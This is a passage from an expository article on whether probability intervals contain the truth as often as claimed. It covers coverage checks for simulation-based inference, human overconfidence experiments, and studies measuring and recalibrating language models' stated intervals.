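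| Stated standard deviation | True value rejected | False value rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 99% |
| 1 | 10% | 91% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 39% |

The conservative scientist almost never rejects the truth but also fails to reject the false value in most experiments. Making up for regions that are twice as wide as necessary usually takes about four times as much data, because standard deviations shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. Collecting that much extra data with a particle collider or a space telescope is expensive.

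Deliberate conservatism is also less necessary when coverage can be checked. Hermans and colleagues point out that the regions can then be relabelled with their measured coverage. The 99.9% regions of the forecaster who states 0.5 have 90% coverage, so a scientist can use them as 90% regions. Relabelling works for reusable networks, which can be tested quickly on thousands of simulated cases. The case for conservatism is strongest for one-off methods and tiny computing budgets, where the check takes too much computation.

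### Penalties during training

Instead of correcting a network afterwards, one can train it to avoid overconfidence. Delaunoy, Hermans and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-Based Inference with Balanced Neural Ratio Estimation*, start from a method that trains a classifier to distinguish genuine pairs of parameters and data from shuffled pairs, in which the two have nothing to do with each other. If d is the ideal classifier's probability that a pair is genuine, then

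posterior = prior × d / (1 − d).

An overconfident classifier gives an overconfident posterior. The ideal classifier is balanced, meaning its average outputs on genuine and shuffled pairs add up to 1. Delaunoy and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss equal to λ times the squared difference between this sum and 1. They prove that a balanced classifier tends to be less confident than the ideal one, but only on average over all pairs.

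With λ = 100, the posteriors were conservative on every benchmark and at every simulation budget, while the ordinary method was often overconfident. However, their average log density at the true values was lower than the ordinary method's, by an amount that shrank as the budget grew. On the particle-collision benchmark with 1,024 simulations, coverage went from too low to too high at a λ of about 25. From a λ of about 1,000, the penalty dominated the training, and the classifier output 0.5 for every pair, which is perfectly balanced but makes the posterior equal to the prior.

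Laplante and colleagues object that such penalties come with no guarantee about the size of the error and may produce uninformative posteriors. They blame overconfidence on overfitting, where a network learns chance features of a small set of simulations. Their method minimises the loss under the worst distribution of data within a chosen distance of the simulated set. A larger distance gives wider posteriors. They report better coverage across their benchmarks when simulations are scarce, and prove that, under certain conditions, the method limits the error in both the posterior and its coverage.

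### The prior passes

A coverage check would not detect a penalty that drives the posterior back to the prior. Software that ignores the data and returns the prior every time behaves like the climatological forecaster. The truths are draws from the prior, so 90% of them land in its 90% highest-density region, and the same holds at every other level. The software also passes simulation-based calibration, because the truth and the L draws all come from the same distribution.

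In the chemist's case, average coverage hides differences between readings. The 90% region of the prior is 0 ± 1.645. Under the exact posterior, the probability that this region contains the truth is 98% after a reading of 0, 82% after a reading of 2 and 58% after a reading of 3. Laplante and colleagues propose a measure that compares these probabilities with the nominal level separately for each dataset, so that the errors can't cancel. Hermans and colleagues recommend reporting coverage together with information gain, which is zero for the prior.

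### Tests from random points

Lemos and colleagues designed a coverage test that can catch the prior. TARP, short for Tests of Accuracy with Random Points, replaces highest-density regions with balls around a reference point:

1. Simulate a true value and a dataset, as before.
2. Choose a reference point somewhere in the space of possible parameter values.
3. Take draws from the stated posterior and record the share that lie closer to the reference point than the truth does.
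4. Repeat for many simulated cases and check whether the shares are uniform.

The share is the probability of the smallest ball around the reference point that reaches the truth, so if the shares are uniform, balls of every level have their nominal coverage. The test doesn't need densities, so it works for networks that only produce samples and for high-dimensional parameters. Lemos and colleagues used it on 256-pixel reconstructed images of galaxies, and 500 simulations were enough to detect a slightly biased method.

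The test can detect software that returns the prior only if the reference points depend on the data. If the chemist's software returns the prior and the reference point is unrelated to the reading, the shares are uniform and the software passes. If the reference point is the reading itself, a draw from the prior is closer to it than the truth is only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for a draw from the correct posterior. Lemos and colleagues found the same with 50 readings per case. Their test missed the fault when the reference points were chosen without regard to the data, but detected it when they were placed near the first reading.

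Their theorem shows that the stated and exact posteriors are identical if coverage is right at every level for every possible way of choosing the reference point from the data, both posteriors are continuous, and the stated one has positive density wherever the exact one does. A real test can't try every way of choosing the reference point and has only finitely many cases, so passing TARP doesn't prove that a posterior is accurate, as *Coverage is not enough* (2026) notes. *GenSBI* (2026), which presents a software package for simulation-based inference, adds that TARP and simulation-based calibration both average over datasets and so can't guarantee a correct posterior for any particular one.

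### Successors to TARP

A TARP curve can show that a posterior is wrong, but when two posteriors both give bad curves, it is hard to tell which is worse. *MIRA* (Sharief, Zeghal and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a single score. The method picks a random centre, draws one value from the stated posterior to set the radius of a ball around that centre, and counts how many of N further draws fall inside the ball. If n do, the case scores (n + 1)/(N + 2) when the truth is also inside and (N − n + 1)/(N + 2) when it is outside.

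For a correct posterior, the ball's probability q is uniform between 0 and 1, and the truth falls inside the ball with probability q. With many draws, the score is close to q when the truth falls inside and 1 − q when it falls outside, so its expected value is the average of q² + (1 − q)², which is 2/3. Overconfident and biased posteriors score lower, down to a minimum of 1/2, and conservative ones score higher. Over 100 cases, the average score of a correct posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.024. In a test on images of handwritten digits, a diffusion model scored close to 2/3 and an older type of network scored about 0.56.

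Sharief and colleagues say that a score of 2/3 is necessary for accuracy but not sufficient. A posterior that is both too wide and off-centre can score 2/3 by accident. The prior also scores 2/3 if the centres don't depend on the data, because the truth then falls in each ball with exactly the probability the prior assigns to that ball.

Remy and colleagues address a different weakness, that pooling reference points can hide errors. Suppose the parameter is a single number and the reference point lies far below all plausible values. The draws closest to it are the lowest ones, so the recorded share is the PIT value. If the reference point lies far above all plausible values, the share is one minus the PIT value. Now suppose the posterior is centred too low and its PIT histogram rises in a straight line from 0 to 2. Either reference point alone would reveal the error, but if half the cases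 use the low point and half the high one, the two slopes cancel and the pooled histogram is flat.

They solve this by measuring the error separately for each rule that assigns reference points to datasets, then averaging the errors. A rule's error is the integral of (F(α) − α)² over all levels α, where F(α) is the coverage of its balls at level α. In the example, the error is 1/30 for each point, so the average is also 1/30, whereas pooling the rules before measuring the error gives 0. They prove that the average is zero only for the exact posterior, provided that the rules can put reference points anywhere and can treat different kinds of dataset differently.

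Because this error can be estimated from draws alone, Remy and colleagues use it as a training penalty. On a problem with eight parameters, they compared it with a penalty on the coverage of highest-density regions. The two trained models had similar highest-density coverage but very different distances from the exact posterior. The researchers also tried the new penalty on three image reconstruction problems with noisy measurements, and judged the results by the MIRA score. It was the only penalty they tested that brought the score within the range expected from chance on all three. Penalties that used proper scores improved coverage, but the posteriors remained overconfident on most of the problems.

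## How often people's and language models' intervals contain the truth

A researcher can test a Bayesian program on thousands of simulated true values, but testing people takes longer. Psychologists ask questions whose answers they can look up, such as the population of a country, and pool the intervals of many participants.

Alpert and Raiffa (1982) ran the best-known early experiments, in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*. Their participants gave 98% intervals for quantities such as annual egg production in the United States. Of 1,000 true values, 426 fell outside the intervals, compared with about 20 expected from a calibrated group. Feedback reduced the misses, but far more than 2% of the true values still fell outside. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, quote Alpert and Raiffa's plea to their participants: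 "For heaven's sake, Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" (A fractile is a value with a stated share of the probability below it.) Later experiments have mostly asked for 80% or 90% intervals, and the 90% intervals typically contain between 30% and 60% of the true values.

### The wording of the question

Coverage depends heavily on how the researcher asks for the interval. Soll and Klayman (2004) compared asking directly for an 80% interval with asking for two numbers, one that the person is 90% sure lies below the truth and one that they are 90% sure lies above it. A consistent person would give the same interval both times, but the direct question led to 39% coverage and the pair of questions to 57%.

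They found that the main fault was narrow intervals, sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been given what the person knew. If errors are normally distributed, an 80% interval that is 40% of the right width contains the truth only 39% of the time. Uneven widths also lower coverage, because making an interval too narrow lowers its coverage more than making it too wide by the same amount raises it. If someone's 80% intervals alternated between half and one and a half times the right width, they would contain the truth only 71% of the time.

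People are less overconfident when they judge someone else's interval than when they produce their own. In *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003) had 20 students produce 50%, 75% and 100% intervals for the populations of randomly chosen countries, 120 intervals each. Another 20 students stated the probability that each of those intervals contained the truth. They were overconfident by about 10 percentage points, significantly less than the students who had produced the intervals. When this second group then produced intervals, they became as overconfident as the first.

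Hansson and colleagues suggest that this happens because people remember a few similar cases and treat them as the whole population. Someone asked about Burma might recall the populations of three other Asian countries and give the range from the smallest to the largest as a 100% interval. As with a perfect weather ensemble of three members, the truth would fall outside that range half the time. In earlier experiments, 100% intervals contained about 40% of the truths, which is what two or three remembered countries would give. The range would need 19 countries to reach 90% coverage.

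A student judging an interval recalls a few countries, as when producing one, but reports what share of them lies inside the interval. That share is a noisy estimate, but it is nearly right on average, even from three or four countries. The explanation therefore predicts almost no overconfidence among the judges, whereas Hansson and colleagues observed 10 points. They suggest that different students remember the same countries, so the judge's sample has the same errors as the producer's.

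The same researchers used this finding to reduce overconfidence. In *Subjective probability intervals* (Winman, Hansson and Juslin, 2004), people judged the probability that an interval contained the true value, and the procedure adjusted the interval's width in response, which made them less overconfident. Another approach is to divide the whole range of values into bins and have people distribute 100% probability among them. In dissertation experiments at Carnegie Mellon University, Haran found that intervals derived from these bins contained the true value significantly more often than 90% intervals people stated directly or intervals formed from separate estimates of the 5th and 95th percentiles.

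### Overconfidence, or a different question answered?

Since the wording matters so much, narrow intervals might not reflect what people believe. Dorst and Mandelkern argue in *The case for overconfidence is overstated* that people who give an interval are trading accuracy against informativeness, as they do in conversation. A dinner guest who says they'll arrive at "5:30ish" would be right more often if they said "between 5 and 8", but the host would learn less. Asking directly for an interval rewards narrowness, while asking "How confident are you that the UK has at least 60 million people?" doesn't, because "95%" is no more informative an answer than "50%".

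Two of the findings they cite fit this account well. In one study, people's 99% intervals were about as wide as their 75% intervals, which would be very odd if the widths came from a probability distribution in their heads. In another, people gave ten 90% intervals and then estimated how many of the ten contained the truth. Their average estimate was six, although they would have said nine if they believed their own 90% intervals.

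One reader objected that participants who understand what 90% means, and have a reason to get it right, are still making a mistake if they answer a different question. Dorst replied that most experiments don't give participants such a reason, and that creating one is hard. If the researcher pays for overall calibration, a participant can give nine intervals from zero to infinity and one extremely narrow interval.

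The interval score, which the statistician Robert Winkler published in 1972, solves that problem. It adds the width of each interval to a penalty for each miss, and lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance by which the truth lies outside. Moving the lower end down by one unit adds one unit of width and removes 20 units of penalty whenever the truth lies below it, so the move improves the expected score as long as the probability of a truth down there exceeds 1/20. The same reasoning applies to the upper end, so the interval with the best expected score runs from the person's 5th percentile to their 95th. An experiment that paid people by this score, and explained it to them, could show how much of the narrowness is conversational habit.

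The experiments with bins suggest that habit is not the whole explanation. Soll and colleagues gave people ready-made bins and asked, for example, how long a randomly chosen full-time worker in Philadelphia would take to get to work. The true distribution came from census data. Across three experiments, people's distributions were about as concentrated as the true ones. They should have been wider, because people were unsure what the true distributions were. Soll and colleagues conclude that people know they are ignorant but don't know how to express it by spreading out the probability.

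The two explanations are compatible. A 90% interval that contains the truth half the time misleads anyone who relies on it, whether it came from overconfidence or from conversational habit. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy. Asking a better question helps if the underlying belief is sound, but fixing an ill-founded belief takes more information or a correction.

### Experts and professional forecasters

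Experts and novices were about equally overconfident in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, where McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego about both the IT industry and the university. If small samples in memory cause overconfidence, experts should do better, because they remember more cases. The experts' intervals did have centres closer to the truth, which raised coverage, but they were also narrower, which lowered it by about as much. They were still more useful than the novices' intervals, because they were narrower at about the same coverage.

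Experts' coverage improves when they choose their own confidence level. A study quoted in the blog post *How To Survey Confidence* asked experts for a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit and a best guess, and then how confident they were in the interval. After adjustment to a common 80% confidence level, the intervals covered 68.1% of true values, a shortfall of 11.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 20.3).

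Company finance chiefs did much worse at forecasting the stock market. Over ten years from 2001, the economists Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey collected more than 13,300 stated distributions from these executives for the next year's return on the S&P 500 share index. They asked the executives for a return with a 1-in-10 chance of a lower outcome and another with a 1-in-10 chance of a higher one, which together make an 80% interval. Only 36% of the intervals contained the actual return, even though asking for the two ends separately had helped Soll and Klayman's participants. The executives lowered the bottom of their intervals in turbulent times, but not by enough, and their coverage was worst then.

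Professional economists' distributions are sometimes too narrow and sometimes too wide. Michael Clements (2014) found that respondents to the US Survey of Professional Forecasters tend to be overconfident a year or more ahead and underconfident at short horizons. Kenneth Wallis (2003) was the first to test the Bank of England's fan charts, which give a full probability distribution for inflation in each future quarter. The current-quarter forecasts were well calibrated. The one-year-ahead forecasts were too spread out and gave too much probability to high inflation, so outcomes fell in the upper part of the distributions less often than they should have.

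### What language models state

Researchers can ask a language model for an interval in the same words they would use with a person. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) uses 500 estimation puzzles from a school science competition, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Each answer is a power of ten, and the models gave a range of powers. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) uses 400 population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely high in conscientiousness. Qin and Andriushchenko asked for forecasts of quantities in the news and let the models search a fixed collection of older articles before answering.

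| Study | Cases | Models | Nominal level | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | 500 | 3 small commercial models | 99% | about 65% on average |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | 1,000 | 11 | 90% | 61.5% to 79.1% |
| Hobor and colleagues | 400 | 11 | 95% | 9% to 44% |

Every model in the table is overconfident, by amounts similar to people's. In Qin and Andriushchenko's study, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest coverage, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest. Newer models mostly did better than older ones from the same company, so later models may well be less overconfident.

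Coverage alone again ranks the models imperfectly. GPT-5.1's intervals contained 74.6% of the true values, slightly fewer than GPT-5.4's, but had a clearly better interval score (computed on logarithms so that questions about billions don't outweigh questions about percentages). Claude Sonnet 4.5's intervals contained 68.0% despite being wide, so its central guesses were often far off.

The very low coverage in Hobor and colleagues' study may come partly from the wording. Their example question asks for a percentage and "a 95% confidence interval". In survey reports, that phrase describes sampling error, which is about 4 percentage points either way for a share of 40% among 500 respondents. A model that supplied that kind of interval would give a narrow one however unsure it was of the percentage. Poor central guesses also lower coverage. Claude Opus 4.5, whose typical error was about 23%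 of the true value, gave intervals that contained the truth 42.6% of the time, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, with a typical error of about 90%, had coverage of 9.5%.

Extra reasoning has had mixed effects. Hobor and colleagues found that letting models reason longer widened their intervals but did not significantly change coverage. Qin and Andriushchenko found that Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% at low reasoning effort to 73% at high effort, while GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort.

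They also report that coverage falls as the true value grows. Most models' intervals contain more than 80% of true values between 1 and 10, but most contain less than 65% of those above 100,000. Grouping cases by their true value would lower even an ideal forecaster's coverage among the largest values, but this effect is probably modest here, because people and models can usually tell from a question whether the answer will be in the tens or the millions.

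*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked six models for whole distributions instead of intervals. For each of 178 statistics, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes, the models chose a normal, beta or log-normal distribution and stated its parameters. The researchers compared these distributions with estimates made from only five random records from the data behind each statistic. On the continuous ranked probability score, o4-mini was about level with the five-record estimates for company finance (a ratio of 1.01, where higher is worse), slightly worse for health (1.17) and much worse for jobs and pay (2.42). The paper uses this score to measure calibration, but like any proper score it also rewards accurate guesses.

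### Whether coverage follows the level requested

Epstein and colleagues found that coverage barely changed with the requested confidence level, although a forecaster who understands the request should cover the truth more often at 99% than at 90%. They propose that on each attempt a model "perceives" only a random slice of its own distribution, containing a share β of the probability, and treats that slice as the whole distribution. The central interval at level c then contains a share c of the slice's probability, so its coverage is β × c if the full distribution is calibrated. The table compares GPT-4o-mini's results with this prediction for β = 0.65.

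| Nominal level | Coverage of stated interval | Prediction, β = 0.65 | Coverage from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 59% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 62% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 64% | 90% |

The prediction fits about as well as can be expected with 500 questions, where chance moves coverage by about 2 points. But it would fit almost as well even if the model gave the same interval at every level. Testing lower levels would distinguish these two explanations. At 50%, the slice theory predicts 33% coverage, while an unchanging interval would still cover about 62%.

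The last column uses the probabilities that the model computes for each possible next piece of text. Epstein and colleagues read off the probability of each power of ten and added the most probable ones until their total reached the nominal level, which gives a highest-density region for a discrete distribution. These regions contained the truth at rates much closer to their nominal levels than the intervals the model wrote out. GPT-4o-mini's stated intervals are narrower than its own probabilities imply, as were those of the people who expected six of their ten 90% intervals to be right. However, the regions had a worse interval score at the 90% level (33.3 against 27.9).

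Larger models widen their intervals when asked for a higher confidence level, but not by enough. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals, coverage fell further short of the requested level as that level rose. Leaving the level out of the prompt lowered coverage from 75% to 68% for GPT-5.4 and from 74% to 67% for Opus 4.6, so a range given without a requested level deserves less trust than one requested at 90%.

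### Recalibrating the intervals

Conformal prediction, which sets margins from past misses, can widen these intervals until they reach nominal coverage. Epstein and colleagues measured how far the true values fell outside the stated intervals on 500 separate training questions, then used those distances to move both ends of every new interval outwards by the same margin. Coverage on the test questions came close to nominal for all three models. The interval score, which penalizes both width and misses, improved by 25% at the 90% level and by 59% at the 99% level, even though the intervals were wider.

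Hobor and colleagues scaled the margin to the width of each stated interval, so wider intervals received larger corrections. Coverage approached 95% for most combinations of model and dataset. By their formula, the margin on each side of the estimate is 2 to 5 times the full width of the original interval. This makes the new interval 4 to 10 times as wide, although they describe the correction as an expansion of 2 to 5 times. For an estimate of 20%, an interval from 18% to 22% would become 12% to 28% with the smallest correction and 0% to 40% with the largest.

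Their recommended minimum of 15 past cases for each model and subject is also too low. Guaranteeing 95% coverage takes at least 19, because with fewer, even a margin as wide as the largest past miss is too narrow. With 30 cases, about the number in each of their groups, the rule sets the margin by the largest miss, so one freak error can make every later interval enormous.

It is less clear that such corrections would work for people. The psychologist Jonathan Baron, quoted in the blog post *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), thinks that no mathematical fix will work consistently because the problem is psychological. He thinks some changes to the questioning might help a lot. People who learn that their intervals will be tripled in width can also respond by giving narrower ones. A fixed language model with a fixed prompt can't adapt like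 that, although a new version or a new topic can make the old correction wrong.

### When many cases share a cause

All the executives who answered the stock market survey in a given quarter were forecasting the same return, so the 13,300 distributions are forecasts of only about 40 outcomes. The one-year returns forecast in successive quarters also overlap by nine months. When the S&P 500 fell by 38% in 2008, every executive whose interval at the end of 2007 did not extend that low missed for the same reason.

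In the most extreme case, the executives would all hit or all miss together each year, and the survey would amount to only ten separate observations. A calibrated group would then hit in four or fewer of the ten years only 0.6% of the time. The 36% coverage is therefore still strong evidence of overconfidence, but far weaker than it would be if the 13,300 hits and misses were independent.

Shared causes of error can also make calibrated forecasts look miscalibrated. Suppose an economist issues calibrated normal forecasts of growth for 100 regions, and half the variance of each error comes from a national business cycle. In a year when the cycle turns out exactly as expected, 98% of outcomes land in the 90% intervals, which makes the intervals look too wide. In a recession two standard deviations worse than expected, only 63% do, and nearly all the rest fall below their intervals. The PIT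 histogram for that year slopes steeply, as if the economist were usually too optimistic.

Adding regions hardly improves the estimate of coverage. Coverage varies from year to year around 90%, with a standard deviation of about 12 points however many regions there are, so one year of forecasts gives about as much information as six independent cases. Several years of data help much more, provided they include some bad years.

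The Bank of England's fan charts would look too wide or far too narrow depending on the period checked. Wallis tested forecasts from the first few years of the charts, when inflation was low and steady, and found the year-ahead distributions too wide. In November 2021 the Bank expected inflation to peak at about 5% in April 2022, but it reached 9% that month and 11.1% in October. The Bank's other 2021 forecasts for 2022 were also far too low, because they all preceded the same surge in energy prices. The Bayesian models that Grob and colleagues tested failed in similar clusters.

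Qin and Andriushchenko's 1,000 questions resolved within five months, so one event could affect many answers. If the hits on any two questions had a correlation of 0.01, the 1,000 questions would give about as much information as 90 independent ones, and the best model's 79.1% coverage would still be more than three standard errors below 90%. With a correlation of 0.1, they would give only as much as ten, and the shortfall could be chance. The questions range from sports to court cases, which makes the smaller correlation more plausible. The 11 models all answered the same questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 11 separate studies would be.

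Many intervals can also miss together because of a forecaster's habit. Hobor and colleagues' questions about American health had no common event behind them, since the survey was years old, but the models' estimates had a median of 18.0% where the true median was 40.3%. A habit of underestimating puts many truths above their intervals at once, and a margin learned from the health questions would be far too wide for subjects where the models don't underestimate.
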